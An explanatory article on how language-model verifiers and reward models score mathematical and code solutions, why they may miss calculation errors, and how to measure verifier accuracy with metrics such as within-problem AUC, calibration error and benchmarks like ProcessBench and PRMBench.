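# Why language-model verifiers miss calculation errors and give similar scores to right and wrong code

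## What a verifier does, and the two weaknesses reported in 2024

A language-model verifier reads a problem and a proposed solution and judges whether the solution is correct, without access to the right answer. Its output may be yes or no, or a number that rises with the chance that the solution is right. The model that wrote the solution is called the solver. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines a solver as a function from problems to solutions, $S: X \to Y$, and a verifier as a function from a problem and a solution to 0 or 1, $V: X \times Y \to \{0,1\}$. Much of the research concerns mathematics and programming, because researchers can check the verifier's judgment afterwards by looking up the answer or running the program.

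### Choosing among many attempts

A language model produces text by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same question can yield a different solution on each attempt. Even if most attempts are wrong, one may be right. One of the solvers in *Improving LLM Reasoning through Scaling Inference Computation with Collaborative Verification* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, working on grade-school word problems. It solved about 40% of the problems with greedy decoding, where the model always takes its most probable next token. With 100 random attempts per problem, it produced at least one right solution for about 92% of the problems.

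The Llama solver reached about 54% when a majority vote over the final answers chose among its hundred attempts, and 75% when a verifier chose. *V-STaR* (2024) notes that verifiers also apply to code generation, whereas majority voting does not, because two correct programs for the same task rarely have the same text.

The simplest way to use a verifier is best-of-N, which samples N solutions $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to one problem $x$ and keeps the one with the highest score $r$.

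$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \; r(x, y_i)$$

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained verifiers for this job and released GSM8K, the set of 8,500 word problems that Liang and colleagues later used. With 100 samples per problem, a 6-billion-parameter solver and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter solver. Results improved up to about 400 samples and then got worse, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to the growing risk of drawing a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Gentler schemes include the weighted vote in *OPV* (2025), where the verifier sets how much each solution's answer counts.

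The verifier's mistakes limit every scheme of this kind. Suppose a solver gets 40 of every 100 attempts right, and a verifier accepts 36 of those along with 12 of the 60 wrong ones. A quarter of the accepted attempts are then wrong, and drawing more attempts until one passes does not change that proportion. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* makes the general point that if a verifier sometimes accepts wrong solutions, resampling cannot raise accuracy above a certain limit, however large the computing budget.

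### One solution, four ways to score it

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) includes a word problem about how much Tim saves by replacing his 60-dollar cable package with streaming services. He takes Netflix for 10 dollars and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost 10 dollars each, at 20% off. The bundle costs 20 × 0.8 = 16 dollars, so the new total is 26 dollars and Tim saves 34. The solution the verifier has to judge treats 10 dollars as the normal price of Hulu and Disney Plus together. It therefore prices the bundle at 10 × 0.8 = 8 dollars, gets a total of 18, and concludes that Tim saves 42.

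An outcome reward model gives one number to the whole solution. The developer takes a language model and adds a small output, a scalar head, that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a raw value $z$. A sigmoid function squeezes that value into the range from 0 to 1:

$$r(x, y) = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training pushes $r$ towards 1 on correct solutions and towards 0 on wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues' outcome reward model gave Tim's wrong solution 0.999. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier to make a prediction after every token, which eventually worked better than a single prediction at the end. They labelled a training solution as correct whenever its final answer was correct. Some solutions reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so a verifier trained on these labels learns to give some bad reasoning high scores.

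A process reward model scores each step. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) defines the score of step $t$ as the probability that the step contains no error ($E_t = 0$), given the problem and all steps so far, and the score of the solution as the product over its $K$ steps:

$$r_t = p(E_t = 0 \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t), \qquad r(x, y) = \prod_{t=1}^{K} r_t$$

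Say such a model gives the four steps of Tim's solution 0.98, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.95. The 0.30 is for the bundle price, and the next two steps score high because they follow from the steps before them. The product of the four scores is about 0.27. In the strict version that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, every step scores 0 or 1, so one wrong step makes the solution's score 0. With probabilities, a long solution can score low even if it has no errors, because ten steps at 0.95 each come to only 0.60.

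A likelihood-scored verifier has no separate output for correctness. Its score is the probability that the model assigns to the text of the solution, token by token. Because a longer text is always less probable, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, average the logarithm over the $|y|$ tokens:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The constant $\beta$ is positive, so it does not change the ranking. Suppose Tim's solution has 60 tokens and the verifier gives each a probability of 0.9. With $\beta = 1$, the score is −0.11. If the verifier instead gives a probability of 0.001 to the 10 that should be a 20, the score drops to −0.22.

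An ordinary language model gives high probability to any fluent and familiar text, true or false, so training has to tie the probability to correctness. SimPO, a method that Meng and colleagues designed for teaching models human preferences, does this with pairs. Each pair holds a better text $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, here a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem. The loss for one pair, as *MDPO* (2025) sets it out, is

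$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big( r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - \gamma \big)$$

where $\gamma$ is a margin by which the correct solution should win. Only the difference between two solutions to one problem enters the formula. Nothing fixes what a score of −0.22 means by itself. Such a verifier can rank attempts at the same problem, but it offers no natural cut-off to someone who has a single solution and wants to know whether to accept it.

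A generative verifier writes out its checking first. The developer asks for a step-by-step examination $v$ of the solution, then asks whether the answer is correct, and takes the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. Since one written check may itself go wrong, Zhang and colleagues sample $K$ of them, usually 32, and average:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v^{(i)})$$

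On Tim's solution, their generative verifier detected that the two services cost 20 dollars before the discount, and its averaged score was 0.0015. They chose this example to show the method at its best, so the contrast with 0.999 is weak evidence of how often such large differences occur. A more useful result is the overall improvement on GSM8K, where using the verifier to select among solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model of the time, raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

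A developer can also prompt a general-purpose model to judge, without training it for the task. One prompt in *$V_1$* (2026) asks the model to rate each of two programs with a whole number from 1 to 10, and equal ratings count as a tie. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) found that frontier models at the time were remarkably weak at verification without further help.

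### The claim of October 2024

In section 2.3 of their paper, Liang and colleagues claimed that verifiers of mathematics caught surface-level mistakes but missed calculation errors and deeper logical faults, and that verifiers of code gave similar scores to different programs. They used these weaknesses to motivate a remedy, which was to translate written solutions into programs that a computer can run.

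Tim's problem shows how the kinds of error differ. A surface-level error is visible in the text. For example, a solution might correctly reach the new total of 26 dollars, then add it to 60 instead of subtracting it. Miscopying a number from the question is also a surface-level error. In a calculation error, the method is right but a computed value is wrong. A solution might state that 20 × 0.8 = 18, continue to a total of 28 and report a saving of 32. The later sums are right, so a reader has to do the multiplication to find the error.

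A deep logical error is a flaw in the argument that leaves each later step looking consistent. To solve $x^2 = 3x$, a student divides both sides by $x$ and gets $x = 3$. This satisfies the equation, but dividing by $x$ loses the other solution, $x = 0$. Cobbe and colleagues give a simpler example, in which Cindy carries five school books and the question asks for their total weight. A 6-billion-parameter verifier ranked one solution first out of a hundred candidates. That solution correctly adds the weights of three books but never mentions the other two. Some errors are hard to classify. Tim's overlooked "each" could be a careless reading of the question or a false premise from which everything else follows, and two researchers counting errors by kind might well disagree.

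The paper's evidence for the mathematics weakness includes two examples in its appendix, where Math-Rev, the verifier that Liang and colleagues built for mathematics, scores solutions to word problems with deliberately planted errors. They marked every token to which Math-Rev gave a log-probability below −10, or less than one chance in 22,000. In the first problem, about dog food, the altered solution multiplies 9 by 2.25 where it should divide, and Math-Rev flagged both the operator and the final answer. In the second, a lemonade stand took 15 dollars for large cups at 3 dollars each. The altered solution divides by 2 instead of 3 and gets 7.5 cups, and Math-Rev flagged that error as well.

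The arithmetic in both cases is correct, since 15 divided by 2 is 7.5 and 9 times 2.25 is 20.25. The planted mistakes are a wrong operator and a wrong price, both surface-level, although Liang and colleagues present the second case as a success at pinpointing computational errors. The appendix therefore shows what the verifier caught but includes no test of a correct method with a wrong result. Zhang and colleagues give a real example of that type, a solution that goes wrong while simplifying an algebraic expression. Their outcome reward model scored it 0.827, while their generative verifier scored it 0.438, narrowly rejecting it. Neither model had trained on anything harder than grade-school problems.

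### How Math-Rev and Code-Rev were built, and how they did

Math-Rev and its counterpart for programs, Code-Rev, have about 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. To train them, Liang and colleagues collected correct and wrong solutions from several solvers. They first fine-tuned the models on the correct solutions, then randomly paired correct and wrong solutions to the same problem and trained on the pairs with SimPO. They chose SimPO after comparing several methods on a Mistral model. It beat DPO, an older method of learning from pairs, and both beat an outcome reward model with a scalar head. *V-STaR* had already reported that DPO outperformed this kind of reward model.

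Training on pairs soon left the models unable to write coherent sentences. Math-Rev could still assign probabilities to a finished solution, but it could not work through a calculation in writing before scoring the solution.

Math-Rev still helped a good deal, as the Llama 2 figures show for grade-school problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, choosing by its score beat greedy decoding for all six solvers. Phi-3, with 14 billion parameters, went from about 24% to 51%. Choosing by score also beat a plain majority vote for five of the six. The exception was Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, which had the best greedy result, at 52%. It produced at least one correct solution in 64 attempts for 87% of the problems, but choosing by Math-Rev's score gave only 56.8%, compared with 59% for a majority vote. The verifier therefore passed over many correct solutions to hard problems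 in favour of wrong ones. When Liang and colleagues combined votes with scores, the best setting weighted the verifier's scores heavily for GSM8K but stayed much closer to an ordinary vote for MATH. These totals do not show which kinds of error the verifier missed.

The evidence on code comes from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with tests. Code-Rev chose among programs from five solvers, and Liang and colleagues compared its choice with the solver's single greedy answer. They varied the training data, using either MBPP's training set alone or that set plus MagiCoder-75k, a larger collection of programming examples. They also varied whether Code-Rev's input included, along with the program, a step-by-step description of why it was correct, written by the same model that wrote the program. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the greedy column calculated from the relative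 changes that the paper reports.

| Solver | Greedy answer | Code only | Code and description | Code only, more data | Description and more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma | 70.4 | 64.2 | 67.6 | 65.1 | 70.9 |
| Phi | 72.1 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 73.7 | 75.2 |
| LLaMA3 | 70.1 | 60.4 | 66.2 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| CodeQwen | 79.4 | 75.7 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 80.3 |
| DeepseekCoder | 75.2 | 72.0 | 73.9 | 73.0 | 77.5 |
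| Average | 73.4 | 68.9 | 72.4 | 70.5 | 75.3 |

When trained on MBPP code alone, Code-Rev gave worse results than greedy decoding for four of the five solvers. LLaMA3 lost the most, almost ten points, or 13.8% in relative terms. Adding descriptions recovered more of the loss than adding extra data did, and doing both brought the average to about two points above greedy decoding. The pattern was the same on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with stricter tests.

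Liang and colleagues suggest that errors in code are harder to detect because code is harder to read than ordinary language. The gain from descriptions fits that explanation, but it is less clear whether the gain also supports the claim about similar scores. A verifier that gave nearly the same score to every program would choose almost at random. Random samples tend to be somewhat worse than a greedy answer, so such a verifier would probably produce losses like those in the code-only column. But a verifier whose scores varied widely would also produce losses if it often scored a wrong program highest. The paper doesn't report the pass rate of a randomly chosen program, which would help to distinguish the two cases, or the scores themselves, which would show which is right.

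The paper also does not report what share of each kind of mathematical error Math-Rev detected. Both parts of the claim are therefore observations by people who had worked closely with their own verifiers, supported only indirectly by benchmark totals. These observations justify testing the claim elsewhere, but they are too little evidence to estimate the size of the risk.

A revised version with the missing measurements does not seem to exist. In August 2025, the *Zhenwen Liang* page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed the paper only as a 2024 preprint. The lead author's page in the ACL Anthology, *Zhenwen Liang*, runs into 2026 and has no published version, although that archive covers only conferences on language processing. It does list *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, a 2026 paper by Liang and other colleagues that takes a different approach to the problem.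 They write that style can sway verifiers that judge the surface text, and that confidence measures based on token probabilities are often miscalibrated, meaning they do not match how often the model is right. Their new verifier instead looks for signs of correctness in the solver's internal states.

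## How to test whether a verifier tells right from wrong

Anyone with a verifier and some problems with known answers can measure how the verifier scores right and wrong solutions, a measurement that Liang and colleagues left out.

### Running the test

1. Collect several solutions to each problem from the solver whose work the verifier will judge in practice. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge solutions by all 15, and found that verifiers rejected fewer wrong solutions when the solver was stronger. A test on a weak solver's mistakes can therefore make a verifier look better than it is.

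2. Label every solution right or wrong without using the verifier, usually by comparing the final answer with a reference answer or by running tests.

3. Balance right and wrong solutions, within each problem if possible. Zhou and colleagues drew 64 solutions per problem from each solver and kept eight, four right and four wrong where they had enough of both. Without this balance, most right solutions come from easy problems and most wrong ones from hard problems, and a verifier can do well just by recognising an easy problem.

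4. Run the verifier with the prompt and settings it will have in use, and record the raw score as well as the verdict. Some written verdicts will be unusable, for instance because the verifier hit its length limit before reaching a conclusion. Zhou and colleagues counted each of these as half an acceptance. Dropping them would hide a real failure.

5. Choose any cut-off score on one half of the problems and take the measurements on the other half. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, split problems this way, usually with 32 labelled solutions to each.

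A verifier needs to be tested again when the solver changes. Iyengar found that, with a fixed cut-off, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers more often from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When he set the cut-off separately for each solver, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did.

If a verifier accepts 90 of 100 correct solutions, its measured acceptance rate of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, assuming the solutions are independent. Ten attempts at one problem tend to share the same difficulties, so adding problems reduces the error more than adding attempts.

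### Measures for accepting or rejecting

If the verifier gives verdicts, or scores with a cut-off, two rates describe its mistakes:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{correct solutions accepted}}{\text{all correct solutions}}, \qquad \text{TNR} = \frac{\text{wrong solutions rejected}}{\text{all wrong solutions}}$$

A verifier with a low true positive rate (TPR) rejects much of the correct work it checks, and one with a low true negative rate (TNR) accepts many errors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates. A verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 1, a TNR of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, which is no better than random guessing.

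Neither rate is the chance that an accepted solution is correct. That chance, the precision, also depends on the share $p$ of the solver's attempts that are right:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

The example verifier from earlier accepted 36 of 40 right attempts and 12 of 60 wrong ones, so its TPR is 0.9, its TNR is 0.8 and its precision is 75%. With the same TPR and TNR, precision would be 19% if the solver were right only 5% of the time, and 82% on a balanced test set. Someone deciding whether to trust accepted solutions should therefore calculate precision using the solver's real success rate.

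Iyengar derives what happens when the user draws $N$ attempts at a problem and submits one of those accepted, chosen at random. If the verifier accepts a share $s$ of all attempts, the chance of submitting a correct solution is

$$\text{precision} \times \big(1 - (1-s)^N\big)$$

In the example $s$ is 0.48, so a single attempt gives 36%. This is worse than the 40% the solver achieves without a verifier, because the verifier rejects some correct solutions and there is no other attempt to use instead. The same happened on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for coding agents to fix. With one attempt per issue and a cut-off of 0.5, the verifier lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

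### Measures for scores

AUC needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a random correct solution, with score $r_+$, beats a random wrong one, with score $r_-$, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(r_+ > r_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(r_+ = r_-)$$

An AUC of 1 means a verifier's scores separate right from wrong solutions perfectly, while random scores give an AUC of 0.5. Pooled AUC compares solutions across the whole test set. Within-problem AUC compares only solutions to the same problem, then averages the results over the problems that have both right and wrong solutions. Only within-problem AUC makes much sense for a likelihood-scored verifier such as Math-Rev.

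Calibration error measures how far scores differ from actual success rates. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, sort $n$ solutions by score into ten bins $B_1, \dots, B_{10}$ and compare each bin's average score, conf, with its share of correct solutions, acc:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

This matters to anyone who treats a score as a probability, for example by sending every solution that scores below 0.95 to a human reviewer.

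Best-of-N accuracy is the share of problems on which the highest-scoring of N solutions is correct. It should be compared with the accuracy of a random choice and with the share of problems that have at least one correct solution, which no verifier can exceed. Iyengar proves that as N grows, best-of-N accuracy approaches the share of correct solutions among those with the very highest scores, so a few wrong solutions with top scores can greatly lower it while barely changing AUC. He also found that a combined score from many verifiers picked a correct solution on 86–93% of MATH-500 problems but about 43% of GPQA's graduate-level science questions. On GPQA, accepting or rejecting solutions with a single call to a model judge did better, at 46–49%.

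Labels can also be finer than right and wrong. *Scoring Verifiers* (2025), a benchmark for code verifiers, measures, among other things, whether the verifier ranks the worst solution last and how closely its full ranking matches the true order. It averages each measure over problems.

### A good AUC with the wrong choice every time

Suppose a verifier scores ten solutions to each of two problems. Problem A has nine correct solutions, each scored 0.90, and one wrong solution scored 0.92. Problem B has one correct solution scored 0.30 and nine wrong solutions, each scored 0.32.

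Ten correct and ten wrong solutions can be paired, one correct with one wrong, in 100 ways. In 81 of these pairs, the correct solution is to problem A and scores 0.90, while the wrong one is to problem B and scores 0.32. The correct solution scores lower in the other 19 pairs, so the pooled AUC is 0.81, even though every wrong solution scores higher than every correct solution to the same problem.

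| Measure | Value here | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (cut-off 0.5) | 0.90 | Whether the loss of correct work is acceptable |
| True negative rate (cut-off 0.5) | 0.90 | Whether too many errors would get through |
| Balanced accuracy (cut-off 0.5) | 0.90 | Which verifier to use for verdicts |
| Pooled AUC | 0.81 | Whether a single cut-off could work across problems |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | Whether to read the score as a probability |
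| Within-problem AUC | 0 | Whether to rank attempts at one problem by score |
| Best-of-10 accuracy | 0% | Whether to use best-of-N with this solver |

A random choice would be right 90% of the time on problem A and 10% of the time on problem B, but best-of-10 picks a wrong solution on both. The verifier has learned to tell which problem is easy but can't tell which solution is right. Its scores could help someone decide which problems need a human, but they are useless for choosing a solution.

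A simple scoring rule also produces this pattern. Each solution's score is the share of the other nine attempts at its problem that are correct. In problem A, each correct solution gets 8/9 and the wrong one gets 9/9. In problem B, the correct solution gets 0 and each wrong one gets 1/9. Pooled AUC is again 0.81 and within-problem AUC is again 0.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits pooled AUC into its two sources:

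$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both solutions answer the same problem, and the within-problem term weights all such pairs equally. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.18. In a test with one solution per problem, $\lambda$ is 0, so the AUC doesn't measure how well the verifier chooses between attempts at the same problem.

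A score based only on a problem's difficulty can get a high AUC when solutions to different problems are pooled. Bulut scored 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 using only how often other attempts at the same problem succeeded, and got a pooled AUC of 0.873. He also rebuilt a published probe, a small classifier that predicts success from the solver's internal state after four tokens. Its pooled AUC was 0.849, but its AUC among solutions to the same problem was 0.496, about chance.

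A verifier reads the finished solution, so it has more information than such a probe. Iyengar measured a verifier of software patches at 0.79 pooled and 0.75 within problems, a modest difference. Results can still vary widely between problems. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026), a reward model's within-problem AUC in mathematics averaged 0.597, and the middle half of the problems ranged from 0.443 to 0.785. The reward model in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) usually ranked solutions well in groups that contained both right and wrong ones, with a median of 0.92, but a few bad groups pulled the mean down to 0.79.

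### Equal best-of-N gains, different results in training

Developers also use verifiers in reinforcement learning, where the solver makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers of software agents. Choosing attempts by score helped about equally with both, raising the share of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved by 4.7 percentage points with verifier A and 4.5 with verifier B. When the scores served as rewards, the solver improved steadily with A, but training with B became unstable and collapsed.

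Verifier A's AUC was 0.095 higher than Verifier B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large. Shum and colleagues argue that best-of-N depends only on which attempt scores highest, whereas reinforcement learning uses every score. A wrong attempt with the second-highest score doesn't affect which attempt is selected, but it gets a large reward in training.

The comparison shows that verifiers with similar best-of-N gains can produce different results in training, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. The AUC was calculated over all 16,000 attempts at 500 issues together, so part of the 0.095 difference may come from A being better at separating easy issues from hard ones. Within-problem AUC is more relevant because GSPO, the training method in the paper's main experiments, compares attempts at the same issue. The two verifiers also differed in their training data, and a single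 pair cannot separate the effect of AUC from that of calibration.

Verifiers with similar pooled AUC can also differ in how well they select solutions. On attempts by the solver Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the final SWE-RM verifier had an AUC of 0.783 and an older verifier, from SWE-Gym, had 0.776. When each verifier picked one of 32 attempts per issue, SWE-RM's picks resolved 62.0% of issues. The older verifier's picks resolved 51.2%, no better than the 51.6% the solver resolved with a single attempt. The length of the attempts may explain some of the gap, because the older verifier could read only about 32,000 tokens. In one of the paper's tests, only 12.5% of attempts fit in a window of that size. A test should therefore report how many solutions the verifier could not score.

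### Natural and injected errors

Researchers can test a verifier on natural errors, which are a solver's own mistakes, or on errors they inject into correct solutions, for example by changing a digit or by turning "less than" into "less than or equal to" in a program. When they inject an error, they know its location and type, and the original solution serves as a control. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses one manually checked error per altered solution because natural errors are hard to control. The test in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) includes clean solutions to count false alarms, and repeats the verifier's judgment five times on a subset to check whether detection is stable.

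The way a researcher injects an error changes what the test measures. In Tim's streaming problem, suppose the researcher changes 20 × 0.8 = 16 to 20 × 0.8 = 18 but leaves the next line as 10 + 16 = 26. The verifier can spot the mismatch without multiplying anything. If the researcher instead carries the 18 through to the final answer, the verifier has to check the multiplication, so only this version is a fair test for calculation errors.

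Injected errors may also differ from the natural errors that solvers make. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training models on injected errors to teach them self-correction did not match reinforcement learning, even on toy problems. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment concerned training rather than testing. However, the method in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) beat its baseline on injected errors and kept its advantage on natural errors from a small Qwen model, so the order of two methods can carry over even if their detection rates do not. Natural errors are better for estimating how often a verifier will fail in use, and injected errors are better for finding out which kind of mistake it misses.

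### ProcessBench and PRMBench

Two public mathematics benchmarks represent the two approaches. The first, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has 3,400 natural solutions from 12 solvers to problems from grade school to olympiad level. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the whole solution as correct. Three experts reviewed each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The team discarded a solution if no three experts agreed, which happened with about 30%.

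The verifier has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on wrong solutions, $a_w$, and on correct ones, $a_c$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_w\,a_c}{a_w + a_c}$$

A verifier that never finds an error scores 0, and one with accuracies of 0.2 and 0.9 scores 0.33, although their average is 0.55. The measure $a_w$ is stricter than the true negative rate because rejecting a wrong solution doesn't count if the verifier points to the wrong step. For a process reward model, the prediction can be the first step that scores below 0.5, as in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same three figures on this benchmark.

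For a prompted model, the wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of verifier. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) tested QwQ-32B with three prompts on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench. The model's $F_1$ was 65.4 when the prompt asked for the first bad step, 50.6 for a single yes or no, and 40.1 for a decision on every step. Asking for the first bad step also produced the most invalid judgments, 18.3%.

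Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by having GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K, a collection with human labels on each step, to include particular faults. For one of the nine categories, they instead collected several correct solutions to the same problem. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found more than 92% of the changes sound.

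An average case has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, so a verifier that accepted every step would be right about 84% of the time. To prevent this from looking like skill, Song and colleagues combine two $F_1$ scores, each a harmonic mean of precision and recall. One treats correct steps as the target and the other treats wrong steps as the target:

$$\text{PRMScore} = w_1\,F_1^{\text{neg}} + w_2\,F_1$$

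The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ spread out the models' scores. The models were biased towards accepting steps. For example, ReasonEval-7B, a process reward model, was right on 95.5% of the correct steps but only 21.2% of the wrong ones.

Across seven process reward models, PRMScore did not predict best-of-8 accuracy (rank correlation −0.05). Math-Shepherd's PRMScore was 47.0, below random guessing, but its best-of-8 accuracy was 74.3%, compared with 73.4% for a model that scored 65.5. However, the seven accuracies were so close that chance could easily change their order.

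Neither ProcessBench nor PRMBench isolates calculation errors. ProcessBench's annotators did not record the type of error, and PRMBench's categories include contradiction, missing conditions and redundancy, which does not make a solution wrong.

### When the labels are wrong

Wrong labels make a good verifier look worse. If 10% of the labels in each half of a balanced test are wrong at random, a perfect verifier appears to have a TPR and a TNR of 0.9, and a true AUC of 0.90 is measured as 0.82.

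Mislabelling is rarely random, though. Labelling solutions by their final answers misses more faulty reasoning as problems get harder. Among solutions with the right answer, Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. A verifier that judged every Omni-MATH argument perfectly would therefore appear to wrongly reject more than half of the solutions labelled correct. Incomplete tests cause a similar problem in code because some wrong programs pass them.

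Labels on individual steps also have faults. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) points out that the annotators for PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions, qualified by agreeing with just over 75% of reference labels. It also notes that the automatic labels in the Math-Shepherd dataset record how often a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is correct.

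An example in the PRMBench paper shows how awkward an injected error can be. The problem needs a product of sines, and GPT-4o inserted an unnecessary step that uses the formula for a sum of sines. The formula is a true identity, but the benchmark labels the step "wrong", so a model that accepted it lost credit. The altered solution still reaches the right answer, and it ends with a remark that few solvers would write: "the mistake didn't change the value".

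Automatic graders add further noise. On general questions outside mathematics, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites AUCs against human labels of only 0.61 for a rule-based grader and 0.69 for a model-based one. A test report should name the grader used. It also helps to have a person check the cases where the verifier and the label disagree, since many labelling mistakes will turn up there. The person should also check a random sample of the remaining cases, because the verifier and the label may both be wrong.

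## Which mistakes in mathematics are caught and which pass

A few studies record the type of each mistake, so they can be used to test the 2024 claim about mathematics. The best verifiers of that year did miss calculation errors far more often than surface-level ones. Of the models tested since, some still miss calculation errors most often, but others don't. Verifiers miss a larger share of deep logical errors when the solver is strong than when it is weak.

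### Calculation errors in 2024

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 insert one mistake into each of a set of correct solutions to word problems. The resulting 1,800 cases covered nine kinds of mistake, with 100 cases of each kind from the problem collection GSM8K and 100 from the harder MathQA. Three people checked 180 cases and found that GPT-4 had followed its instructions in 92.5% of them.

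The team then gave the cases to general-purpose models with four requests: to say whether the solution had an error, to find the first wrong step, to name the kind of error, or to correct it. For each request, the models also gave a verdict on the whole solution. The table shows the percentage of wrong solutions that six models recognised as wrong, averaged over the four requests.

| Verifier | Calculation | Wrong operator | Wrong value from the question | Unit conversion | Missing step | All nine kinds |
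|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.1 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| GLM-4 | 46.8 | 94.9 | 93.3 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 67.5 | 73.5 | 69.5 | 54.0 | 82.1 | 65.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.6 | 61.9 | 58.1 | 35.4 | 52.5 | 54.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 12.8 | 47.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 26.5 | 32.8 | 30.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 28.5 |

GPT-4 missed about one wrong operator in 80 but almost one calculation error in three. Wrong operators and miscopied values are surface-level errors, so the part of the 2024 claim about such errors holds by a wide margin for the two best models. A missing step is closer to a deep logical error, and GPT-4 recognised most of those too, though a missing step is fairly easy to see in a word problem of a few lines.

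The weaker models' results are harder to interpret. LLaMA-2-7B seems to match GPT-4 on calculation errors, but all 1,800 solutions were wrong, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. In a separate test with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the open-source models accepted almost all solutions under a short prompt and rejected most when the prompt included a warning about possible errors. Their rates may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt more than skill at checking. A tendency to reject solutions could also inflate GPT-4's figures, but it would not explain why GPT-4 did much worse on one kind of mistake than on the other eight.

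The wording of the prompt also affected detection. On average, the six models recognised 35% of calculation errors when the prompt only asked whether there was an error, and 54% when it asked for the kind of error and defined each kind. Detection across all kinds of error rose by a similar amount, from 53% to 72%. The comparison included no correct solutions, so it is unclear whether the definitions made the models better at finding errors or just more likely to reject any solution.

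The models were also poor at identifying the type of error they had found. GPT-3.5 labeled wrong-operator errors as calculation errors 145 times and labeled them correctly 31 times. A verifier's own labels are therefore an unreliable guide to which kinds of mistake it catches.

### Finding the first wrong step

Li and colleagues injected the errors they tested. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, used solutions that were already wrong: 1,002 to grade-school problems and 2,077 to harder ones from PRM800K. They asked six models to find the first wrong step. The prompt made clear that there was a mistake, so the test measures how well a model locates an error, not whether it would notice one without being told.

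LearnLM-1.5-Pro, which Google built for teaching, was the most accurate model when no reference solution was provided. It identified the step containing the mistake in 55% of the grade-school solutions and 43% of the harder ones, compared with 18% and 10% for random guessing. Giving it a correct solution raised its accuracy only to 64% and 50%. On the grade-school set, about half of the wrong choices were typically within one step of the actual mistake.

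About 13% of the mistakes in the grade-school problems were calculation errors. Srivatsa and colleagues do not report accuracy for each kind of mistake, so their study can't confirm or contradict the 2024 ranking. They did find that when the solver had misunderstood the question, models that failed to locate the mistake tended to pick a step well after it. The models' wrong guesses showed no such tendency for calculation errors. Perhaps a misreading becomes noticeable only when a later step conflicts with the question, whereas a calculation error creates no conflict at any step.

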